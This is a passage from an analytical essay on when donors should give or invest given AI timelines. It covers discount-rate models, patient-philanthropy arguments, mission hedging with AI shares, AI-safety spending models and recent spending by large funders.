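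The group has predicted the direction of AI progress well, but its speed less reliably. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive model assigned a probability of less than 4% to the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report three months later. Its forecasts therefore went from somewhat too fast to much too slow within a year.

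A bond investor could take the November forecast seriously and still have good reasons not to sell. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which investors can't take for granted. It also covers only what AI will be able to do, and investors need to know how soon factories, hospitals and builders will produce more as a result. But the forecast makes the bond market easier to test. If AI that can do all white-collar work arrives by 2028 and growth takes off soon afterwards, a ten-year real yield of 2.9% will have been far too low.

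People have underestimated the speed of AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but it seems to have solved one in September 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

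Superforecasters are probably the closest match to professional investors, since both are careful generalists who start from historical trends. Superforecasters' errors are therefore a reason to suspect that investors underestimated AI too. But Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The $100 billion of revenue that arrived sooner than superforecasters expected is about 0.3% of American GDP. So investors who were badly wrong about what AI could do may still have been right about growth so far, which is what matters for bonds.

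## Donor models: when a high return is a reason to wait

If investors came to expect transformative AI, anyone with money to invest could earn a very high return. A donor who invested her money for a decade could then give away several times as much. Whether she would do more good by waiting depends on why the return is high.

### The rule for one dollar

Suppose the donor has one dollar, which she can give away today or invest for a year. At a real return r, with continuous compounding, it grows to e^r dollars. She then has to discount those dollars for:

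- her own impatience, ρ_d, which is zero if she cares as much about people next year as about people today
- her beneficiaries' rising incomes, because if their consumption grows at g_b, an extra dollar next year does them only e^(−ηg_b) times as much good
- the annual risk, m, that the money never does any good.

Putting these together gives

good from waiting a year / good from giving now = e^(r − ρ_d − ηg_b − m)

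so waiting wins if

r > ρ_d + ηg_b + m

A donor who earns a 5% return and has no impatience gains 1% a year by waiting if η = 1, her beneficiaries' consumption grows by 3% a year, and the annual risk is 1%. If she waits ten years to give, she does about 10.5% more good than if she gives now.

The last term covers several risks. *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* (Dickens, 2021) lists existential catastrophe, expropriation and value drift, in which the donor or her successors stop caring about the original purpose. The rule doesn't depend on how poor the beneficiaries are. Their poverty is a reason to help them instead of somebody richer, but it doesn't determine when to help them.

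### Why AI drops out

The donor's return comes from the same market as everyone else's, so the Euler equation applies to it. Leaving uncertainty aside for now, r = ρ + ηg + δ, where ρ is the impatience of investors in general. Extinction is also one of the risks in m, so we can write m = δ + x, where x covers the risks to the donor's fund alone. If she agrees with investors about growth and extinction, the annual gain from waiting is

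r − ρ_d − ηg_b − m = (ρ − ρ_d) + η(g − g_b) − x

The chance of extinction cancels out because it raises the return and the risk of waiting by the same amount. If the beneficiaries' consumption grows as fast as everyone else's, growth cancels out too, leaving only the gap in impatience minus the risks to the fund.

The table uses η = 1, a market impatience of 1%, a donor impatience of zero and no risk to the fund.

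| Average growth | Beneficiaries' growth | Annual chance of extinction | Real return | Annual gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 11% | 1% |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 1% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 11% | 9% |
| 2% | 6% | 0% | 3% | −3% |

At an 11% return, the donor has three times as much money after ten years, compared with 1.35 times at 3%. But if everyone's consumption grows by 10% a year, her beneficiaries are 2.7 times as rich by then, so waiting lets her do 10.5% more good, the same gain as in an ordinary economy. In the extinction row, she earns 8% a year, but there is a 39% chance that nobody is left to help after ten years.

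A gain of 1% a year is also easy to lose. If there is a 1% annual chance that the fund's trustees waste the money, waiting gains nothing, even at a return of 11%.

### Beneficiaries who miss the boom

The fourth row is the best case for waiting. If the world economy grows by 10% a year and the beneficiaries' consumption by only 2%, waiting gains 9% a year, so a donation does about 2.5 times as much good after ten years and six times as much after 20. If AI made the beneficiaries 2% poorer each year, the gain would be 13% a year.

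But the cost of helping people depends on more than their incomes. Suppose a charity spends most of its money on nurses, whose wages rise by 10% a year with the rest of the economy. Its work gets 10% more expensive each year even if its patients stay poor, and the gain from waiting falls to 1%. (If AI could do the nurses' work cheaply, the gain might exceed 9%.) Other people would also have far more to give. After 20 years of 10% growth, the average person is more than seven times as rich, and governments or other donors may already have paid for the best projects.

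Growth also doesn't cancel out if the donor and the market use different values of η. A donor may use a higher value than investors do because she puts special weight on helping people while they are badly off. Faster growth is then a reason for her to give sooner, even if everyone shares in it. If her η is 1.5 and the market's is 1, waiting gains nothing at 2% growth and loses 4% a year at 10% growth.

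### What a higher yield means for a donor

A donor who sees real yields rise therefore needs to know why. The table shows how a one-point rise in the real return changes the annual gain from waiting for a donor who shares investors' beliefs.

| Cause of the rise | Change in the annual gain |
|---|---|
| Faster growth, shared by the beneficiaries | None |
| Faster growth that the beneficiaries miss | +1 point |
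| A higher chance of extinction | None |
| More impatient investors | +1 point |
| Compensation for expected losses from default | None |
| Tight monetary policy | Up to +1 point |

Tight monetary policy helps a patient donor most if it doesn't affect the people she wants to help. If it puts them out of work, they need the money now, and that offsets some or all of the higher return. A higher term premium is useful to a donor who has already decided to give in ten years. She can buy a ten-year TIPS, hold it to maturity and collect the extra yield without worrying about the bond's price in the meantime. A donor who wants to be able to give at any moment bears the risk that the price will be down when she sells.

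The rise in real yields during 2026 probably has several of these causes. It strengthens the case for waiting if it mostly reflects tight monetary policy or companies competing for savings, but not if it mostly reflects a fear of default.

Shares raise the same problem, because much of their extra return is compensation for risk. Suppose shares return either 20% or −10%, with equal chances, which makes 5% on average. In the good case, beneficiaries are also better off, and a dollar does 0.9 times as much good as usual. In the bad case it does 1.1 times as much. The expected good from a dollar in shares is then

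½ × (1.20 × 0.9) + ½ × (0.90 × 1.1) = 1.035

which is exactly what a safe bond paying 3.5% would achieve. The equity premium is a real advantage only for a donor whose beneficiaries don't suffer when share prices fall. Uncertainty about growth works the other way for safe bonds. It lowers their yield because they still pay in bad times, but a donor whose beneficiaries face the same bad times gets that benefit too, so a low yield isn't as bad for her as it looks.

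### Trammell's case for patience

Philip Trammell first made the argument from impatience in a short forum post, *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018). RPTP is the "rate of pure time preference", or impatience. Trammell supposes that investments return 7% a year and that people discount their own future welfare by 2% a year. If they are content with how much they save, the cost of a given amount of welfare must be rising by only 5% a year. A donor with no impatience can therefore do 2% more good by investing for a year before giving. This is the cancellation result with ρ = 2% and ηg = 5%.

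One objection is that cheap ways of helping the very poor are disappearing faster than that. Elie Hassenfeld of the charity evaluator GiveWell reportedly argued that childhood vaccination was once the most cost-effective form of charity, but that about 80% of children now get vaccines and the rest are extremely hard to reach. Trammell accepts that this could make giving now better than giving next year. But the cost of the best way to do good can't rise faster than 5% a year indefinitely, because a donor can always give money to ordinary investors for their own consumption, and the cost of doing good that way rises by 5% a year.

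In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020), Trammell quantified this limit. He assumed that global poverty disappears and that the donor can find only investors in rich countries to help. After 279 years of 2% growth, those investors are 250 times as rich as today, but a fund earning 4.4% has grown by a factor of 165,000. With η = 1, investing a dollar therefore does 165,000 / 250 = 660 times as much good as giving it to a typical investor now. Trammell estimates that this is slightly more good than giving it to the world's poorest people today would do.

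The example is deliberately unfavourable to waiting, but 279 years is a very long time to rely on a foundation. It also assumes that money improves the lives of people 250 times richer than today's investors, and that the donor gives no extra moral weight to the badly off. The argument therefore shows that waiting should eventually do more good than giving now if the money survives. That is a much weaker claim than saying a donor today should wait.

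*Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, a forum post from December 2025, gives an example less favourable to waiting. It compares giving $10 billion now with investing it at 7% for a century. At GiveWell's estimate of up to $5,500 per life, the money would save at least 1.8 million lives today. By 2126 it would have grown to $8.68 trillion, but if the poorest countries were by then as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million. The fund would then save about 1.2 million lives, 36% fewer than giving now.

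In this example the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year, half a point more than the fund earns. At a return of 7.5% the two options would be almost equal, and at 5% the fund would save fewer than 200,000 lives. So the answer depends almost entirely on guesses about a century of returns and growth. Trammell replied in the comments that the argument implies only that giving would probably do more good at some later date, and doesn't favour waiting 100 years in particular.

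### Recipients who could invest for themselves

The same post raises the question of why the donor should do the investing. If poor people received the $10 billion now and put it in the same index fund, they or their descendants would have the same $8.68 trillion in 2126. If they preferred to spend it on food and medicine, spending it would presumably be better for them.

Trammell answers that people are impatient and care less about their descendants than about themselves. A donor who counts every generation equally should therefore be more patient than her beneficiaries would like. This is consistent, but the case for waiting then rests on a moral claim as well as a financial one. A donor who thinks she should respect her beneficiaries' choices has to adopt their impatience, and then the remaining 1 or 2% disappears.

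Some recipients also have good reasons besides impatience to want money early. Suppose a family expects its consumption to double in ten years but can't borrow. With η = 1, the value of an extra dollar to the family falls by about 7% a year, so if a donor invests at 3% instead of giving now, the donation's value to the family falls by about 4% a year.

### Are investors really impatient?

Trammell thinks his argument is most likely to fail in what it assumes about impatience. One reader of the 2018 post asked why financial advisers want to know how much risk their clients can tolerate but never how impatient they are. Trammell replied that advisers do ask how much money clients want by age 65, and that the answers reflect impatience. He also cited conflicting research. Gabaix and Laibson (2017) argue that people may seem impatient only because future rewards are more uncertain, while Clark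 and colleagues (2016) suggest that impatience explains more of the variation in retirement saving than attitudes to risk do.

In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell says that a 100-year lease on land costs about 90% as much as owning it outright, so ownership after the first century accounts for only about 10% of the price. This implies that buyers discount future rents at a rate about 2.3 percentage points a year higher than the rate at which rents grow. Some of that gap may reflect impatience, but some must reflect the risk that war, taxes or a change in the law will wipe out the owner's claim.

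Another reader objected that safe real returns have often been close to zero or negative. In November 2021, the 30-year real yield was −0.44%, so a donor who held safe bonds, and whose beneficiaries' consumption was growing by 2% a year, seemed to lose about 2.4% a year by waiting. At the yield of about 3% in August 2026, the same calculation gives a gain of about 1% a year. The 2021 yield shows that a donor can't assume there will be a gain from investors' impatience, though it doesn't prove that investors were patient, since they may have accepted a low yield for safety.

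Trammell also argues that uncertainty about returns favours waiting, because returns compound. If they are equally likely to be 0% or 10% a year for a century, a fund grows by an average factor of about 6,900, compared with 130 at a guaranteed 5%. The advantage shrinks once we allow for economic growth, since returns are likely to be highest when everyone is getting rich. Suppose instead that waiting is equally likely to increase the good a donation does by 0% or 2% a year. After a century, the donation does 4.2 times as much good on average, compared with 2.7 times at a guaranteed 1%. Uncertainty then raises the average by a factor of 1.5, instead of more than 50.

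### Donors who can move a whole cause

The rule above is for a donor too small to affect how much good the next dollar does. A large donor has to spread her giving over time, because funding everything at once would use up the best opportunities. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, another post by Dickens, treats this as a Ramsey problem, in which a donor decides how to spread spending over many years. For a donor who is the only funder of a cause, the standard solution is

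share of the fund to give each year = [D + (ε − 1)r] / ε

Here D is the donor's total discount rate, including the risk of losing the money and any decline in the value of the work, and ε measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as the cause gets more funding. If doubling the budget halves the value of an extra dollar, then ε = 1 and the donor should give away a share D of the money each year, whatever the return.

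If ε = 2 and D = 0.5%, she should give 2.25% of the fund each year at a return of 4%, and 4.25% at a return of 8%. The higher return makes her give more now because she will be able to fund the cause so generously later that extra dollars then will do little. A higher return is a reason for her to wait only if ε is less than 1.

Most causes have several funders, who may differ in patience. Trammell studied this case in two papers, *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) and *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021). In the simplest version, patient donors give nothing at first and impatient donors give nothing later.

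For example, let ε = 1 and the return be 4%. The impatient donors have a discount rate of 3%, so they give away 3% of their money each year and their giving grows by 1% a year. A patient donor has a discount rate of 0.5%. Each year that she waits, her dollar grows by 4%, but she loses 0.5% to discounting and 1% because the cause is better funded, so she gains 2.5% a year for as long as the impatient donors provide all the funding. The table shows how long she should wait if the other donors don't react to her.

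| Patient donor's share of all the money | Years before she gives anything | Good from an invested dollar, relative to giving it now |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 | 3.8 times |
| 10% | 127 | 24 times |
| 1% | 207 | 176 times |

The smaller her share, the longer it takes before she can change the cause's total funding much, and the more she gains by waiting. Trammell proves more generally that the patient donor's relative gain grows without limit as her share shrinks to zero. In practice the impatient donors would react, because if they know that a patient donor will pay for the later years, they can spend their own money even sooner. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage. A patient donor who becomes rich enough can counter this by subsidising the others' future spending.

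Trammell's 2020 paper concludes that patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. That seems too confident as practical advice. An extra 2.5% annual risk of losing the fund would remove all the gain in the table, and the table assumes that returns and other donors' behaviour stay the same for up to two centuries. A law that forced the fund to pay out 5% a year would make it shrink, because it earns only 4%. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* cites the philosopher David Thorstad's claim that most Western democracies already prohibit this kind of accumulation.

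Trammell argues that the opportunity to gain by waiting will end at some point, so patient donors should eventually give, even though the argument, taken literally, might also seem to imply that they never should. The opportunity could end because patient investors get richer than everyone else and eventually own so much that returns no longer reflect other people's impatience, because profitable investments run out, or because somebody seizes the money.

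### Investing to Give

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, tried to estimate the gain over a more realistic period. Its *Investing to give report* (2020) uses the example of a donor called Mary, who can either give $1 million now or put it in an index fund for ten years. The model multiplies three factors: the financial return, the chance that the money still goes to a good cause (persistence), and the change in how much good the best available projects do per dollar.

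| Mary's aim | Average good from waiting, relative to giving now | Chance that waiting does more good |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the long-term future | 9 times | 70% |
| Helping people alive today | 2.1 times | 50% |
| Reducing animal suffering | 4.2 times | 60% |

For the long-term future, the 90% range runs from 0.1 to almost 40. An average of 9 after ten years equals a gain of 22% a year, which is far more than impatience could explain. Financial returns account for only a small part of this gain, since Founders Pledge expects the money to roughly double in the typical case, before inflation. Most of the rest comes from learning, because many of the experts surveyed saw a real chance that research would find projects at least ten times as good as the best ones known in 2020.

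The average of 9 can mislead because a few very good outcomes can dominate an average ratio. If waiting were equally likely to be ten times better or ten times worse than giving now, the average ratio of later to now would be 5.05. The average ratio of now to later would also be 5.05, so the number alone would be no reason to wait. The 70% figure is more useful, although it depends on the same survey, which Founders Pledge admits had important limitations and revealed disagreement among the experts. For people alive today, where researchers have already done much more work, waiting is better only half the time.

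Founders Pledge found that persistence had the least influence on the result. A fund can limit value drift by legally binding itself to spend on charity, and being a separate legal entity can protect it from its founder's bankruptcy. It is reasonable to expect these safeguards to work for ten years, but harder to believe they will work for 200. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to invest for the long term. Both funds survived, but by 1990 Philadelphia's had $2.3 million, less than half of Boston's $5 million. A loyal trustee would also preserve a founder's moral mistakes. The Rhodes Scholarships, for example, were open only to men until the 1970s.

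By design, the model leaves out giving that compounds, such as spending on recruiting donors, which can bring in more money later. Founders Pledge thinks the returns on such spending could match or exceed those on investments. Trammell agrees and counts it as investment, but only if the new donors are also patient and their money would otherwise have done much less good. If a dollar of fundraising brings in $1.30 a year later, but half of that would have gone to equally good charities anyway, the fundraising adds only $0.65, a return of −35%.

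Founders Pledge concluded that investing is promising for donors who want to help the long-term future, but not that it is clearly better than giving now. It also pointed out that investing, unlike giving, lets a donor change her mind next year. This flexibility is most valuable if exceptional opportunities turn up occasionally. But donors can keep it by holding on to their own money, so it doesn't by itself justify a special fund.

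### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge set up such a fund anyway. It started with $1 million from founding supporters, as a trust within the charity's British entity (Hoeijmakers 2021, *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*). Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page lists $3,249,320 currently invested. The money is in a global share index fund, and Trammell sits on the committee that decides when to spend it.

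The committee makes one small grant a year, worth less than 1% of the fund, to keep in practice. It gave away $2,000 in 2023, $2,600 in 2024 and $5,393 in 2025. The 2025 grant went to METR for its work measuring AI capabilities, including the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Larger grants have to wait for what Founders Pledge calls an extraordinary time, need or opportunity.

Trammell's view of Covid-19 illustrates how high that bar is. In March 2020 he thought patient donors should probably not increase their spending in response, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments were already willing to pay. He would rather they save the money for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, or until they are rich enough to make a real difference.

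The fund is still a long way from that. It plans to broaden its investments when it reaches $10 million, and it will become an independent charity after ten years or when it reaches $100 million. At a real return of 7% and without new contributions, it would take about 17 years to reach $10 million in today's money and about 51 years to reach $100 million.

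## Donors who expect AI sooner than the bond market does

Only a donor who agrees with investors about AI can ignore it when choosing between giving now and waiting, because the return on her money compensates her for whatever she expects. A donor who expects AI sooner than investors do earns a return based on beliefs she thinks are wrong.

### The cost of waiting in bonds

Suppose bonds pay a real return of 3% a year, which is consistent with investors expecting 2% growth and no extinction. A donor with no impatience and η = 1 expects her beneficiaries' consumption to grow by 10% a year. If she holds bonds, her money grows by 3% each year, but an extra dollar does 10% less good, so the good she can do with her money falls by about 7% a year.

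| What the donor expects | Annual gain from waiting in bonds | Good from giving in ten years, relative to now |
|---|---|---|
| The same as investors | +1% | 1.11 |
| 10% growth, shared by her beneficiaries | −7% | 0.50 |
| 10% growth that her beneficiaries miss | +1% | 1.11 |
| 2% growth and a 5% annual chance of extinction | −4% | 0.67 |

A donor who mostly trusts the bond market may still have reason to give early. Waiting ten years halves the good she does if the boom happens and increases it by only 11% if investors are correct. Giving now is therefore better if she thinks the boom has more than about a 17% chance of happening.

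These figures assume that the boom starts now and that bonds keep paying 3%. If the donor expects it in five years, she gains 1% a year by waiting until then. Once investors recognise the boom, short-term rates should rise to about 11%, which brings her gain back to 1% a year. Short-term bonds therefore suit a donor who wants to keep some money safe, because she can reinvest at the new rate. By contrast, a 20-year zero-coupon bond would lose 80% of its price if its yield rose from 3% to 11%.

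Extinction would make all of a donor's unspent money useless at once, so the date she expects it limits how long she can wait to give. If she is sure it will come in 2035 and her grants take three years to have an effect, 2032 is the last year when giving makes sense.

AI safety research has to be finished by the time AI arrives, so a donor who funds it faces that deadline even if AI turns out well. Suppose she sees a 50% chance that AI arrives within five years, with the same chance of arrival each year. Her money would have to earn about 14% a year just to make up for the chance of being too late. With a median of ten years it would have to earn about 7%, and with a median of 20 years about 3.5%. Bonds that pay 3% fall short in all three cases.

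### Giving sooner, borrowing and short selling

Giving sooner is the simplest response, and it works even if investors never change their minds. Kaufman's *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* describes a household that had given half its income since 2014 and drew on savings to give 81% in 2025. One reason was that people who got rich from AI will probably give more soon, and money spent now can set up organisations to use those donations well. The main drawback is that the donor can't take the money back if AI is slow to arrive. A very large donor may also run out of good projects.

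Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing to give, which requires more confidence than giving away savings. Suppose a donor borrows at a real 5% and repays the loan after ten years with money she would otherwise have donated then. If her beneficiaries' consumption grows by 10% a year, the later donation she gives up would have done only 61% as much good as the one she makes now. If it grows by 2%, the later donation would have done 35% more good. To justify borrowing, she needs about a 47% chance of being right about the faster growth, compared with 17% when she uses her own savings. A donor whose job AI might take also has to consider whether she will still earn enough to repay the loan.

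Selling long-term bonds short makes the donor money if yields rise, but only after other investors have come to share her view. That could suit an AI safety donor, since the money might arrive just as the problem becomes urgent. But in Andrews and Farboodi's event study, yields fell around good news about AI, so a short seller would have lost money in those weeks.

### Mission hedging

The remaining option is to hold shares that gain if AI succeeds. The theory comes from the economist Brigitte Roth Tran's *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), which considers a foundation that wants to reduce some harmful activity. The foundation invests its endowment, then an outside event changes both the amount of harm and the returns on the investments, and the foundation spends everything it has on fighting the harm. Roth Tran uses the term "mission hedging" for buying extra shares in companies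 that profit from the harm, so that the foundation has more money when there is more harm to fight.

The standard example is a foundation that fights lung cancer and owns tobacco shares. Suppose its advertising persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit. If smoking increases, the same campaign helps more people, and the tobacco shares give the foundation more money to run it. A foundation that trains unemployed people should avoid shares that fall in recessions, when it needs money most.

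Let V be the good that the foundation's next dollar does. If it moves a dollar from asset k to asset j, the expected good changes by

Cov(V, r_j − r_k) + E[V] × E[r_j − r_k]

The covariance is positive if asset j does better than asset k when money is most useful. Asset j can then be worth holding even if its average return is slightly lower. But if a dollar does the same good in every situation, V is constant, so the covariance is zero and only the average return matters.

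Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. AI shares gain 50% if it is fast and lose 40% if it is slow, while bonds return 5% either way. Both earn 5% on average, so any difference in the table comes from the covariance.

| Donor | Good per dollar if AI is fast | Good per dollar if AI is slow | Expected good from $1 in AI shares | Expected good from $1 in bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
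| AI safety, money still useful | 2 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.58 |
| AI safety, too late to spend it | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Poverty relief, beneficiaries share the boom | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Poverty relief, beneficiaries miss the boom | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Poverty relief, AI makes beneficiaries poorer | 1.5 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.31 |

For a donor who funds poverty relief, AI shares are a hedge only if AI makes poor people poorer. If AI makes them richer, the shares gain most when each dollar she gives does less good. She may still want the shares because she expects a higher return than other investors do, but that is an ordinary bet on AI, and the return has to be high enough to make up for her donations doing less good.

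It is harder to say whether donors to AI safety should hedge. Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, compares research to drawing ideas from an urn. If AI is far away, somebody else will probably draw the crucial idea eventually, so one more draw adds little. If AI is close, an extra draw is worth more, which favours hedging. But fast progress might leave too little time for any amount of research to succeed, and then money is worth more if AI is slow. Dickens admits that the functions used to model this are more or less made up.

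A hedge also has to track the thing it is meant to hedge. Dickens estimated that a simple portfolio of AI shares would have a correlation with AI progress of 0.3 at best. Between 2008 and 2021, the correlation with performance on AI benchmarks was 0.17 for an index of chip companies and 0.15 for the S&P 500. Under most of the assumptions Dickens tried, a donor did better with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money than with an AI hedge. In a version of the model where money simply compounds until AI arrives, hedging did not come out ahead with any reasonable inputs.

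Those data end before ChatGPT's release, when AI was a small part of Google's business and nobody could buy shares in a leading AI lab on the stock market. The correlation is probably higher now, but a share price also depends on profits, competition and regulation, not only on what AI can do.

The main index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026 (24/7 Wall St., 2026). During the slump, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for AI sharply earlier. A donor who shared that view and whose money was in chip shares had a quarter less to give just when she had more reason to give quickly.

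A much larger fall is possible. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading labs are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft reported an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that major AI safety funders are heavily exposed to AI shares. Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding would be less valuable in that world. That is correct if the crash happens because AI has stalled. But if shares crash because of a credit squeeze, or because a government favours one lab over another, AI could keep advancing while AI safety funders run out of money.

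Each donor also has a reason to hold fewer AI shares because other funders of the same cause own them too. If AI arrives soon and the shares rise, the cause will have plenty of money, and an extra dollar will do less good. If the shares fall, a donor who kept her money elsewhere will be able to fund projects that nobody else can.

Some people object to buying AI shares because it might speed up AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this argument in the comments on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. The basic version of Roth Tran's model assumes that the investment doesn't affect the harm. This is a fair approximation for a small purchase from another shareholder, since the company receives no money from the sale, but a poor one for a large investment in a young AI company.

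### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

How much should AI safety funders spend each year? Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, treat them as a single funder who can buy research or influence over AI developers, and who invests whatever is left. With Cook's best guesses for the parameters, the main equations are

dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

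dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

M is money, R is research and I is influence. The amounts spent each year on research and influence are x and y. Doubling the annual research budget produces only 23% more new research. Influence has a half-life of less than three years, and it gets more expensive as others compete for it, so c falls over time. The funder starts with $4 billion for AI safety, which grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5% a year.

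In the model, the chance that AI goes well is an S-shaped function of research and influence when AI arrives. An extra dollar therefore helps most when the funder is partly prepared, and does little when the funder is very unprepared or already well prepared. The best spending plan maximizes the chance of success, averaged over possible arrival dates, after a 2% annual discount for other catastrophes.

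The table shows the recommended annual spending for 2022 to 2030 as a share of the funder's money, with a range where Cook and Corlouer's text contains more than one figure.

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

All of these are well above the 3% or less that Cook and Corlouer thought funders were spending at the time. The bottom row varies most because of the S-shape. If the problem is hard and AI is close, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve at all. If AI is decades away, she can save and reach it later.

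The gain from following the plan also depends on timelines. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the plan improves the expected outcome by 39% if the problem is of medium difficulty and the median timeline is 2030, but by only 12% if the median is 2050. If the problem is hard and the median is 2050, the gain is less than 2%.

In one sensitivity test, giving the funder ten times as much starting money only about doubles its score, from 0.32 to 0.67, so even a very large return for all funders together would have limited value. In another, the score rises by 56% if the funder can recognise that AI is about a year away and spend 20% of its money in that year. That is a good reason to keep some money in reserve, although the best plan in the model then also involves spending faster beforehand.

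The exact percentages are not very reliable. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook spent only about five minutes thinking about some of the estimates. It leaves out research funded by other people, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It also assumes the same investment return whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, so it can't show whether AI shares would change the answer. The model assigns no value to money left over when AI arrives, whereas an earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, assigns it some.

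Effective altruist funders' wealth was estimated at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks. The model did not include this kind of risk, and a 2% discount rate is hardly high enough to account for it.

The finding that funders should spend faster if timelines are short is more robust than the percentages. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken timeline. A funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines and switches to short ones does 40% better by changing her spending plan. Switching in the other direction gains 20%. So a funder who can't decide between the two should probably lean towards spending quickly.

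### Saving for the intelligence explosion

A newer argument is that donors should wait to give even if they expect AI soon. In Forethought's 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, philosopher Will MacAskill and researcher Tom Davidson say they think a donor who foresees a period of rapid AI self-improvement could multiply her money by 10 to 100. She could then hire millions of AI workers instead of waiting for charities to find and train staff. On this view, the most useful spending starts when AI arrives, so donors don't need to treat its arrival as a deadline for giving.

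According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of her money before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, thinks she should give away 30 to 50%. Spread evenly from August 2026, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% a year and Manifund's is 10 to 18%. The figures in Cook and Corlouer's 2030 column are higher than both.

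Manifund's main argument is that other future donors already own AI shares. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion now and make up half of all funding, or wait until it has grown to $10 billion. By then, the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give would also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, so her share would be 1%. Her investment return wouldn't increase her share, because the other donors' money would grow at the same rate. If her impact is proportional to her share, giving now would do 50 times as much good as waiting. If the others were waiting to give $40 billion a year instead of $100 billion, giving now would still do 20 times as much good.

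That arithmetic assumes a given share of funding is equally valuable in both periods, which MacAskill disputes. As one commenter on the forum version of Manifund's post explained, MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are. If most of the important decisions come during the intelligence explosion, spending 1% of the funding then could matter more than spending half of it now. But donors would need organisations that can use the money well, and Manifund points out that these take years to build. MacAskill and Davidson also concede that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and MacAskill worries that good philanthropy may depend on slow, real-world learning that AI can't speed up.

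A growth explosion may also change what money buys, for example by making research very cheap while land and political influence stay expensive. Donors may even lose their endowments if governments seize them or property rights break down.

### Large funders in 2025 and 2026

The largest AI safety funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is speeding up its giving. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50%. According to BusinessDay, it expects to grow by 50% in both 2026 and 2027, which would bring the annual total to about $2.3 billion.

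A larger total doesn't necessarily mean a higher spending rate, because the couple's assets have grown too. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the stake was expected to be worth billions when the company listed in November 2026. But Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that the couple are approaching "a spend-down rate", a pace that would eventually use up the money. GiveWell attributes a renewed commitment of $175 million partly to Good Ventures' larger assets and partly to its wish to spend them faster.

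The change is clearest in AI and biosecurity. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving describes shorter grant investigations and encourages grantees to consider bigger budgets for computing and salaries. It made most of its grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks in a single year. The largest for AI safety was $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

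Much of the money that could fund future donations is still in AI shares. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a possible $40 billion a year in new giving that depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Some of the new money will go to poverty relief. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces one such promise, so the foundation's funding for mosquito nets will depend partly on how AI companies perform.

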